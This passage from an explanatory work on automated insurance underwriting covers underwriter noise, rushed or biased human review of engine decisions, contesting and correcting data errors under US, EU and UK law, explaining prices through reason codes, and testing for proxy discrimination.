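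In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision researcher Olivier Sibony define bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of those errors. Underwriters' judgments have both bias, because people who follow the same mistaken guide will repeat its mistake, and noise, which can be much greater than their employers realise.

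### The noise audit

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an experiment at an unnamed insurance company. Executives wrote detailed descriptions of five representative cases for underwriters and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what claims will cost and negotiate settlements. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about disagreement. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, dates the study to 2015 and reports that 48 underwriters took part.

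For each pair of answers to the same case, the researchers divided the difference by the average. Most of the company's executives had expected a result of 10% or less, and 10% was also the median guess of 828 executives from various industries. The actual median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. For example, two underwriters might quote $9,500 and $16,700:

($16,700 − $9,500) / $13,100 = 55%

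Half of the pairs differed by even more. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that such errors don't cancel out. If the right price is $13,100, the insurer undercharges one customer by $3,600 and probably loses the other, whose quote is too high, to a competitor.

The audit gives good reason to doubt that an underwriter's decision is the correct one, but it applies less well to the policies that engines usually bind. Conversable Economist (2019), an economics blog, quotes Kahneman as saying that the cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud, not insuring cars. Car underwriters usually start from a table of price factors, which leaves less room for disagreement. The audit also measured prices, not decisions to accept or decline, and it could not show which underwriter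 was right. An engine that quoted $9,500 every time would have no noise but could still be badly wrong.

Experience does not seem to solve the problem. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in an article also called *Noise*, report average differences of 48% and 60% in audits at two financial firms, and 46% and 62% among staff with at least five years in the job. They suggest that long experience makes people more confident but not necessarily more accurate, because most professionals rarely get quick, clear feedback on their decisions.

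Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise. If 12 underwriters assess the same risk and their errors are independent, averaging their judgments cuts the typical random error to about 29% of its original size (1/√12). Kahneman said that 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave only their shared bias, but some noise would remain. Twelve assessments might be worth the expense for a bank's fraud policy, but not for a $700 car policy.

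*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriters. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is awkward for insurers that send their hardest cases to underwriters. The paper attributes the gap partly to people's limited ability to analyse complex problems and partly to conflicts between the underwriters' interests and the lender's. An insurance underwriter who can telephone the applicant may do better, because the call can add information the engine lacked. The chance to learn something new about a case is therefore a better reason to refer it than difficulty alone.

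### When a reviewer would have caught the mistake

To catch an engine's mistake, a reviewer needs enough time, information that did not come from the engine, the competence to interpret it and the authority to overrule the engine. If each condition holds in 80% of reviews, independently of the others, all four hold in only 41% (0.8⁴). In the earlier referral example, reducing the share of mistakes caught from 70% to 41% would raise the chance of error above which a review is worthwhile from about 3% to about 5%.

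Liberty Mutual said a person reviews each of its cases, yet it dropped the Hoovers' home insurance over moss that a roofing inspector could not find. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred photograph as the software can easily reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Reviews that last a second

The best-known example of rushed review comes from health insurance claims. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have needed 25,000 hours.

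An algorithm called PXDX checked whether each patient's test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. When it wasn't, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months. One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

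Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and the trade publication Becker's quoted it as calling the report "riddled with factual errors". Cigna said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. In a later ProPublica article, Cigna said any savings went to its clients. In a statement read on PBS, the US public broadcaster, it said automation gave its doctors time for more complex reviews.

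Automation may well have freed doctors for harder cases, but 1.2 seconds is still too short for a medical review of the claims it denied. Underwriting an application is different from judging a claim, so we can't infer from this case how common such brief reviews are among underwriters. It does show that a doctor's or underwriter's signature is poor evidence that anyone examined the file.

### Following the software's advice

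Even reviewers with plenty of time may accept a wrong answer because a program gave it. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters chose an unusually high error rate, so these figures are not estimates for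 a working hospital.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. This suggests that experienced underwriters may be less prone to it when reviewing familiar risks, although the mammogram experiment found it in experts doing a familiar kind of task.

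Low overall rates of harm can also be misleading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI improved pathologists' accuracy overall. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. An insurer likewise has to look separately at the cases its engine gets wrong, because if the engine is right 98% of the time, an underwriter who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time and catch no mistakes.

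One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. *Noise* describes a school admissions office that used to hide the first reader's ratings from the second, but stopped because the two disagreed so often. Letting the second reader see the first's ratings removed the disagreement without showing which reader was right.

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing an AI's can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25% in only 67 of 560 assisted assessments. The recorded first estimates made it possible to tell that 29 of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but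 it made the resulting errors larger.

The software's explanations are a poor substitute for independent evidence. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. An underwriter should therefore be able to open the original driving record, not just the engine's summary.

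### Skill, effort and authority

A reviewer's competence matters most when the error is in applying a rule. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented values, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. An untrained person checking an underwriting engine might notice a misspelled street but miss that the grocery limit applies to part of the shop.

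Training may help people reject wrong AI advice without making them more likely to accept right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but were not correspondingly more willing to follow right advice.

Even a small extra task discourages people from overruling software. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. If an underwriter must write a justification to overrule the engine but can approve its decision with one click, some mistakes will probably go uncorrected because approval is easier.

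Production targets can also weaken a reviewer's authority. In an article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group, a former Cigna doctor said that colleagues used the phrase "click and close" for quickly denying cases that nurses had prepared, and that careful reviewers fell behind. Cigna replied that its doctors may not "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and that it expects thorough, independent reviews.

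Giving underwriters full authority to override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people given discretion usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm, and that US judges often make decisions worse when they do so. An insurer should therefore track both how often its underwriters change decisions and whether those changes turn out to be right.

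Automation bias also removes one advantage of human review, which is that different underwriters tend to make different mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's mistakes are more systematic when they correct a machine's suggestions than when they work alone. Underwriters who all trust the same engine can therefore repeat the same mistakes.

### Reviewing everything, the doubtful cases or a sample

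Suppose an engine makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, which requires about 104 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If each spent only six hours a day reviewing, the insurer would need 139. A reviewer working the full eight hours would check 96 cases. If the engine is wrong 2% of the time, about two of those would contain a mistake, and it is easy to stop looking for mistakes after a long run of correct decisions.

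The next table compares this with two cheaper approaches. It uses the earlier figures of $42 per review, $2,000 per wrong acceptance and a 70% chance that a review catches one, and treats all 10,000 decisions as acceptances. It also assumes that the engine can pick out the most doubtful tenth of cases and that these contain 60% of the mistakes.

| Cases reviewed | Reviewers | Daily cost | Mistakes caught | Loss avoided |
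| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 | 104 | $420,000 | 140 | $280,000 |
| The 1,000 most doubtful | About 10 | $42,000 | 84 | $168,000 |
| A random 100 | About 1 | $4,200 | 1.4 | $2,800 |

Reviewing every case loses money here, while reviewing only those the engine flags as uncertain saves $126,000 a day after costs. But that approach depends on the engine flagging the decisions it is likely to get wrong. If a faulty rule stops it from flagging timber houses, none of them will reach an underwriter.

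The random sample loses $1,400 a day, but it can find such a fault. If the fault affects 1% of acceptances and a reviewer recognises it 70% of the time, 100 random reviews a day have about a 50% chance of finding at least one case on the first day and a 97% chance within five days. The insurer would still need a few similar cases to recognise a pattern. It makes sense to review doubtful cases for protection and a random sample for measurement, and to record the results separately.

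In a review of *Noise* for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling points out that in manufacturing, preventing defects early works better than adding inspectors. He suggests that lenders may likewise gain more from improving their data than from training underwriters. If an insurer's reviewer finds the same fact missing from ten files, the insurer can add a question about it to the application form.

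### When applicants no longer expect a check

Checks also affect what applicants write on the form. A smoker who expects a blood test has a reason to admit smoking, because the test will probably reveal it. Insurers call this the sentinel effect.

Morant (2019) explains in *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting* that insurers often test the rules for a new accelerated programme on old applications from people who expected a medical examination. Those people were probably more honest than future applicants who learn that they may avoid one. If so, the rules will perform worse in use than in the trial, by an amount that Morant describes as very difficult to estimate.

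Seeman and Herzog found that 40% of the tobacco users identified in Munich Re's data had not disclosed their use. The checks identified just over 1,400 users among some 33,000 people, so the 40% represents about 560 people, or less than 2% of everyone checked. The nondisclosure rate was 1.5 times as high in random holdouts as in post-issue audits, probably because laboratory tests reveal more smokers than doctors' records do. The audits therefore probably missed some users, and the true rate may be above 40%.

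The figure does not measure deterrence, which would require a comparison with similar applicants who expected a test. Seeman and Herzog say that the possibility of a test encourages both applicants and agents to be honest, but they do not say by how much. Their data also do not show that more smokers are learning to hide their habit. Among programmes with several years of results, non-disclosure rose in about as many programmes as it fell in.

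Agents can adapt to an insurer's checks faster than applicants can, because most people apply for life insurance only a few times, while an agent may submit hundreds of applications and learn which answers lead to quick acceptance. Agents also earn commission on the sales. Shoppers can learn some of the same things by getting repeated quotes online. Most agents and shoppers may be honest, but an insurer that removes a check should expect the answers it receives to change.

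An underwriter's review does little to deter false answers that the underwriter cannot check, such as a smoker's claim on a form not to smoke. Random testing deters more people because nobody can be sure of avoiding it, and an insurer can strengthen the effect by telling applicants that it tests some of them. Morant also describes targeted holdouts, which use a model to select people who are more likely to be hiding something, such as smoking. If these people withdraw, the insurer has probably avoided bad risks, whereas withdrawals from a random group may include many good customers.

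### Losing the people who can review

Junior underwriters traditionally learn on simple cases. If the engine handles all of these, new underwriters may have to start with the hardest ones. In *Noise*, one underwriter recalls that she discussed 75% of her cases with her supervisor as a newcomer, and no longer needed to after a few years. Automation can remove many of those discussions along with the routine work. That could weaken later reviews, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were the best at resisting wrong advice.

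A 2026 survey shows that senior underwriters worry about this, but it does not show that skills have declined. Coleman Parkes, a research firm, questioned 350 senior people in commercial and specialty insurance in the United Kingdom and the United States for *hyperexponential's Underwriting Edge Report 2026*. Among their top three concerns, 44% named senior underwriters leaving without passing on their judgment, and 40% named AI deciding too early and harming the craft. Only 15% said their firm had found a way to capture what its best underwriters know, according to hyperexponential's *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026).

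The survey measured opinions and did not test anyone's decisions. It left out junior underwriters and personal insurance, where automation has probably gone furthest. Experts also leave because they retire, whatever software their employer uses. Rosanes (2026) points out in *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* that hyperexponential sells software to the departments it surveyed.

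An underwriter can also accept thousands of ordinary houses without learning which acceptances were mistakes, and so become more confident without becoming more accurate. Swiss Re's *AI in Life & Health underwriting and claims* recommends "productive friction", such as appointing someone to argue against the software's answer. An insurer could also give the 100 random cases to junior underwriters, who would decide each one before seeing the engine's answer and then discuss any differences with a senior colleague. The discussions would take longer than five minutes a case, but they would help train future reviewers while the insurer tested the engine.

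## Explaining, contesting and correcting decisions

An applicant who was shown the list of accidents in her file would notice at once if two of them were somebody else's, but an underwriter can read the whole file and miss the error.

Suppose a driver named Ann Carter buys car insurance online in the United States. She has never had an accident, but a data supplier has matched her to the record of another Ann Carter, who caused two. The insurer starts from $800 and applies four price factors:

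| Feature | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Two at-fault accidents | 1.45 |
| Credit-based insurance score a little worse than neutral | 1.10 |
| High annual mileage | 1.05 |
| Car kept in a garage | 0.90 |

Carter pays $1,205.82 for the year. Without the accidents she would have paid $831.60, so the mistake costs her $374.22.

### From the notice to the refund

To get that money back, Carter needs all of the following to happen:

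1. The insurer tells her that a supplier's report counted against her.
2. She orders her file from the supplier and finds the two accidents.
3. She disputes them, and the supplier investigates.
4. The supplier corrects her file.
5. The insurer learns of the correction.
6. It prices the application again with the right record.
7. It refunds the difference. If it had declined her, it offers her cover.

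US law often gives the supplier 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if Carter sends more information during that time. The supplier has to pass her dispute to the other Ann Carter's insurer, which reported the accidents. That insurer checks its files, finds two real accidents with the right dates and amounts, and confirms them. The supplier may then close the dispute without changing anything, because nobody checked whose accidents they were. Carter has a better chance if she states that the claims belong to another person and includes her licence number.

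Suppliers can also mishandle a clear dispute. In its 2025 order against Equifax, the credit bureau that sold faulty scores, the CFPB also found that the company had ignored documents consumers sent and let deleted errors return to their files.

Even after a supplier corrects a report, the insurer may not change the price. A US supplier must send the corrected information to companies that received the report in the previous six months, but only if the consumer asks. The federal law does not then require the insurer to recalculate the price. NCOIL's model state law requires this within 30 days, with a refund going back up to 12 months, but only for errors in credit information, which it defines to exclude unrelated data such as accidents. Carter would therefore depend on her state's other insurance rules or the insurer's willingness to help.

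Her insurer could avoid most of this delay. It already holds the supplier's reply and her application, and comparing the two licence numbers takes a minute. It could correct the price that day and leave the supplier to repair the file afterwards.

### What a US notice reveals

The first step in contesting a decision depends on the adverse action notice, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires when information in a consumer report contributes to a refusal, a higher price or worse terms. According to guidance for insurers from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the notice must give the report supplier's name and contact details, state that the supplier did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and explain the consumer's rights to dispute the report and to get a free copy within 60 days.

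The notice does not have to identify the accidents, give specific reasons or state how much the accidents added to the price. Carter learns which company to call, but not what to ask about. If she calls her insurer, it can refer her to the supplier, which can truthfully reply that it did not set the price.

Some state laws require more. Under NCOIL's model law, an insurer that takes adverse action because of credit information must give up to four main reasons, and "poor credit history" is too vague to count as one. The model law also covers only credit information.

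A report can trigger the notice even if it only prompted further enquiries. In one of the FTC's examples, a life insurer investigates an applicant because of an MIB report, then declines the application because of what it finds. The insurer must still send a notice. But the owner of the bicycle shop might not get one, because the act defines a consumer report mainly in terms of personal, family and household insurance.

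People may also throw the notice away. Clearcover, a US car insurer, says on its support site that people who did not buy a policy can ignore the notice. This is poor advice for someone like Carter, because if she turns down a high quote based on false accidents, the next insurer she tries may well buy the same record.

### When a first price counts as an increase

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that the first price an insurer offers a new customer can be an adverse action, which may require a notice. Safeco, a US insurer, had sent new customers no notices, reasoning that a first price cannot be an "increase" because there is no earlier price to compare it with. The court also ruled that an insurer owes a notice only if the credit report left the applicant worse off than if the insurer had not considered it.

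The second ruling decided the case of Ajene Edo, whom GEICO had offered a standard policy instead of its cheaper preferred one. Although a better credit score would have earned him the lower price, GEICO owed him no notice because a neutral score would have put him in the same tier as his own score did.

The case concerned credit reports, but the same statutory wording covers claims reports. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 if it has not checked a driver's history and $850 if a report shows no claims. If Carter's report wrongly lists a claim, she loses the discount and pays $1,000. She gets no notice because that is also the price without a report, even though the error has cost her $150.

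The majority accepted that its rule would hide some errors, but it was more worried that insurers would otherwise have to notify everyone who missed the best price, and that people would start ignoring the notices. John Paul Stevens, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that insurers may choose their own neutral score, and that if they set it low, many people whose credit reports cost them money will never be told.

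The worry about junk mail is reasonable for credit scores, since few people have the best one. It is weaker for accidents, because an insurer could notify only the people whose reports contain any. It could also show the date and type of each accident on the screen before the customer pays, and ask whether any are wrong. Carter would then catch the mistake before it cost her anything, and two dates would reveal little about the other driver.

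A missed notice can be expensive because the test for a price increase changes after the first sale. The court held that at renewal, an increase means a price higher than the customer's previous one. So if Carter's insurer keeps charging her the same inflated premium, it does not have to remind her why.

A customer who did not receive a required notice can sue for actual losses if the insurer was negligent. For a wilful violation, which includes a reckless one, the customer can instead claim $100 to $1,000 and possibly punitive damages. Safeco avoided liability because its reading of an unclear law, though mistaken, was not reckless.

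### Contesting the decision in the EU

In the EU, Carter could challenge the automated decision as well as the data. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of compulsory car insurance very probably qualifies, though a €20 surcharge might not.

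The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An insurer relying on the contract or on consent must let the applicant put her side of the case, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The rules are stricter for health data, so a life insurer will usually need explicit consent.

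The contract exception applies only if automation is "necessary". An insurer binding 40 policies a minute can argue that it could not offer the product without automation. But if its underwriters also decide identical applications by hand, a regulator may conclude that automation is only convenient.

Many insurers buy scores from other companies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. If an insurer declines everyone with a score below 300, the score's supplier is probably making Article 22 decisions too and needs its own exception. The contract exception may not cover the supplier, because it has no contract with the applicant. The ruling is less likely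 to apply if the score is one of 40 features and rarely changes the result. Cases in between remain uncertain because the ruling sets no percentage for how much the score must count.

The Court of Justice of the EU then considered what a person may learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

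A good answer to Carter would be: "We used two at-fault accidents, dated 4 March and 19 August, from this supplier. Without them, your price would be $831.60." If an insurer or supplier considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access.

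The GDPR also gives Carter a right to have false data corrected. It closes one of the gaps in the American process by requiring a company that corrects a record to tell everyone it sent the record to, without being asked, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### The UK's new rules and the EU's proposed ones

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a car insurer no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract and can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based even partly on health data, so life insurers gain much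 less freedom.

The act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. An employee who approves a refusal after 1.2 seconds, the average for the doctors at Cigna, would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws, but the EU has not adopted the change. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would remove most of the insurer's difficulty in meeting the necessity requirement. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

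The member states' governments have changed their position more than once. Their first compromise appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May, a draft by the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, again worded the article as a right and kept the three safeguards. It also stated that a decision can be automated even if a human could make it. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and the two sides cannot negotiate a final text until it does. EU insurers therefore still have to follow the existing Article 22.

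### How an engine produces its reasons

Insurers usually explain decisions with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "at-fault accidents in the last three years". If the price comes from a simple table of factors, the engine can rank the factors by their logarithms. Carter's accidents contribute 0.372, her credit score 0.095 and her mileage 0.049. The garage contributes −0.105, so the engine leaves it out of the reasons for a high price.

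The ranking of reasons depends on which driver Carter is compared with. These figures compare her with a driver whose factors are all 1.00. If the best credit score has a factor of 0.70 and she is compared with a driver who has that score, her credit contributes ln(1.10 / 0.70), or 0.452, and becomes the first reason. Both lists describe the same price correctly, but only the first would lead her directly to the false accidents.

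Complex models have no such table. Suppose a boosted-tree model gives these prices:

| | No accidents | Two accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver aged 40 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Driver aged 22 | $1,100 | $1,700 |

A common method, Shapley values, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Going from the 40-year-old without accidents to the 22-year-old with two, the accidents add $200 if they come first and $600 if age comes first, for an average of $400. Age adds $300 if it comes first and $700 if the accidents come first, for an average of $500. The two averages add up to the $900 difference, and age becomes the main reason because its average is larger.

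But a 22-year-old who gets the false accidents removed will save $600, not $400. She also can't change her age. The Shapley values divide the price fairly among the features, but they don't show how much a correction would save her.

One false record can also affect several features, such as the number of accidents, the months since the last one and the total paid. If the software divides the record's effect among all three, each share may be too small to appear among the top four reasons, even though together they are the main cause of the high price.

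The insurer can measure how much a correction would change the result by deleting the disputed record from the stored data, recomputing every feature and running the engine again. This works for any model, but it cannot show that the record is false. The reason "two at-fault accidents" accurately describes how the engine reached Carter's price, but she needs to see the entries themselves, with their dates and sources, to recognize that the accidents are not hers. A reason such as "insurance score" gives her even less to check.

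### What the insurer must keep

To run the application again exactly, the insurer needs a fuller record than the price and the reason codes:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The applicant's answers and each supplier's unaltered reply | The supplier may have changed its file since |
| The times of requests, replies and timeouts | Nobody can tell whether the engine used a default because data were late |
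| Versions of the feature code, model, rules and price factors | The current versions may give another result |
| Feature values and the rules that applied | Staff can see that the result is wrong but not where it went wrong |
| The score, price, terms, reasons and notice | There is nothing to compare the new run with |
| Any override, with the person, time and reason | The software cannot reproduce what a person decided |

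The new run also has to use the original application date, or an old accident may no longer count and the price will fall for the wrong reason. If a language model extracted any of the facts, the insurer should keep the model's output too.

Staff should run the case twice, first unchanged and then with the accidents removed. If the first run does not reproduce $1,205.82, something is missing from the record, and staff cannot trust the second. Both runs should use the price factors in force when Carter bought the policy. If prices have since risen by 12%, the current factors would give a corrected price of about $931 instead of $831.60, and the insurer would refund about $100 too little.

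The FTC's guidance requires insurers to dispose of consumer reports securely when they have finished using them. An insurer should therefore limit how long it keeps records, setting a period long enough to cover disputes and renewals, and suspend deletion when it discovers a fault.

### Correcting thousands of decisions

Carter's complaint may be the first sign of an error that affects many other customers. If the insurer refunds her and closes the case, anyone else with a mismatched record will keep paying too much.

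In this case, the insurer should search its records for every decision in which the licence number in the supplier's reply differed from the one on the application, rather than rely on complaints to find affected customers. It can then rerun those cases, refund overcharged customers without making them apply, correct their current prices, and offer cover to those it wrongly declined or dropped. Its letter to affected customers should name the supplier, since other insurers may be using the same false record.

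The insurer also has to calculate each refund separately. If a fault overcharges 1,000 people by $100 and undercharges another 1,000 by the same amount, the average price is right, but the insurer still owes the first group $100,000. Billing the second group for a mistake they did not cause would be hard to justify.

Errors can arise in the pricing calculation itself, as they did at the British insurer Direct Line Group. Since January 2022, UK rules have barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. Direct Line applied the rules incorrectly, so some customers paid too much at renewal. In September 2023 it agreed with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, to review past policies and repay those customers, at an estimated cost of £30 million. The review could be thorough because the insurer knew who had renewed and what they had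 paid.

People who never became customers are much harder to compensate. Suppose the matching fault inflated 40,000 quotes by $374.22 each. Normally 5% of those quotes, or 2,000, would lead to a sale, but at the higher price only 800 people bought a policy. The insurer owes those 800 a total of $299,376. Roughly another 1,200 would have bought at the right price, but the insurer cannot tell from its records which of the 39,200 non-buyers they were.

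Their losses also vary. Someone who found cover elsewhere for $850 lost about $18, while someone who paid $1,100 lost about $268. The insurer could invite them to send proof of what they paid, but few people who lost only $18 will search for an old policy.

An applicant whom the engine wrongly declined has no premium to get back and may have gone without insurance. If her house then burned down, the loss could be enormous, and to recover it she would probably have to prove that she would have bought the policy and that it would have covered the fire. The insurer could instead offer to backdate cover in return for the missed premium. Most of those who accepted would be people with losses, so the insurer would pay far more per policy than on ordinary business. That is still fair, because its own mistake prevented it from collecting premiums from the applicants who had no losses.

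An insurer needs an applicant's name and address to make even this offer. If it deletes declined applications after a month, it can't write to those applicants afterwards, although it can still repay customers it overcharged because it keeps their files for years.

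## Testing for unfair discrimination and answering to regulators

A driver can dispute an accident wrongly attributed to her, but she cannot tell from her own quote whether an underwriting engine declines people of her ethnic group more often than others with similar records. Detecting this requires comparing thousands of decisions, and usually only the insurer has them.

### Accurate distinctions that the law still bars

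US law lets insurers charge different prices when costs differ, such as a higher premium for a driver with two recent crashes. Under the usual standard, rates may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, as the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) restates. Traditionally, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if people with the same expected costs pay different prices. The standard applies whatever method produced the rate, so an insurer is still responsible for an unlawful price set by a model.

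Insurers may not use some characteristics, even if they predict claims. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers price by sex, and since December 2012 insurers in the EU have had to charge men and women the same for new policies. US life insurers generally still charge men more, because men die younger on average. Bans on using race are far more widespread. Such bans exist mainly because people do not choose these characteristics and legislators do not want insurance to add to the disadvantages that some groups already face.

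### How a van can stand in for a man

Deleting a barred characteristic from a model does not remove its influence. Suppose an EU motor insurer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers. Each year 12% of the men and 8% of the women make a claim, whatever they drive, but more of the men own vans:

| | Customers | Expected claims | Claim rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van owners | 700 men, 100 women | 92 | 11.5% |
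| Everyone else | 300 men, 900 women | 108 | 9.0% |

A model built without data on sex will charge van owners more because they claim 28% more often. In this example, owning a van does not affect risk. It predicts claims only because van owners are more likely than other customers to be men, which makes it a proxy for sex, the barred characteristic. A woman with a van pays a price based on a claim rate of 11.5%, although her true rate is 8%.

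An analyst can show that vans are a proxy for sex by adding sex to a test copy of the model. The price factor for vans then falls from 1.28 to 1.00. If vans themselves were riskier, the factor would stay above 1.00. The insurer could also fit the model with sex included and then price every customer as if they were half male and half female. In this example, everybody would get a rate of 10%, and the insurer would still collect enough for the expected 200 claims.

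Real features are rarely such pure proxies. A postcode may predict crashes because of its busy roads and also reveal the likely ethnicity of its residents. Removing the postcode may achieve little if the model can infer much of the same information from the customer's occupation, car and credit history.

### Fair prices or equal outcomes

Many actuaries defend using a feature by showing that it predicts claims. On this view, equal treatment means charging people with equal risks the same price, and a price gap between groups is acceptable if it matches a gap in their claim costs. An insurer that ignored the difference in costs would also risk losing its safer customers.

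Critics object that a feature can predict claims and still carry past discrimination into the price. Poorer neighbourhoods may have worse roads and more burglaries, and recorded traffic violations depend on whom the police stop as well as on who drives badly. People may therefore pay more through no fault of their own.

Part of this disagreement is about facts an insurer can check. If drivers with a speeding ticket file 20% more claims than other drivers in one group but only 5% more in another, a single price factor of 1.15 overcharges ticketed drivers in the second group. If the ticket predicts claims equally well in both groups, the remaining question is whether people should pay for a real risk they did not create, which an insurer cannot settle by testing the model.

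An underwriting engine can't always assess risk accurately and accept equal shares of different groups. Suppose 40% of applicants in one group and 28% in another are too risky for the insurer. An engine that classified everyone correctly would accept 60% of the first group and 72% of the second. To accept equal shares, it would have to accept some applicants from the first group who are too risky or refuse some from the second who are not.

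Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits a rule that puts people of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An insurer can more easily justify a rule that predicts well, but the justification is weaker if a less harmful rule would work nearly as well.

### Running the test

Few insurers record race, so analysts estimate it from names and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 members of group A and four in 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying each surname share by the neighbourhood rate per 10,000 gives weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B, so the chance that the applicant belongs to group B is 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or about 73%.

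If the method estimates a 73% probability that a person belongs to group B, the analyst should count that person as 0.73 of a member instead of rounding up to one. The method uses neighbourhood to estimate race, and neighbourhood may also affect the price, so the test can confuse the effects of race and neighbourhood. The method also can't estimate disability or sexual orientation. An insurer can check the race estimates against a sample of customers who volunteer their race, and it should make sure the underwriting engine can't access any of this data.

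The analyst compares acceptances, prices and referrals between the groups. If the engine accepts 60% of group A and 72% of group B, the ratio is 60 / 72, or 0.83. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign in hiring, but 0.80 is a rule of thumb and not a general legal standard for insurance. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts acceptances or declines. The same engine declines 40% of group A and 28% of group B, a ratio of 1.43, which makes the gap look much larger.

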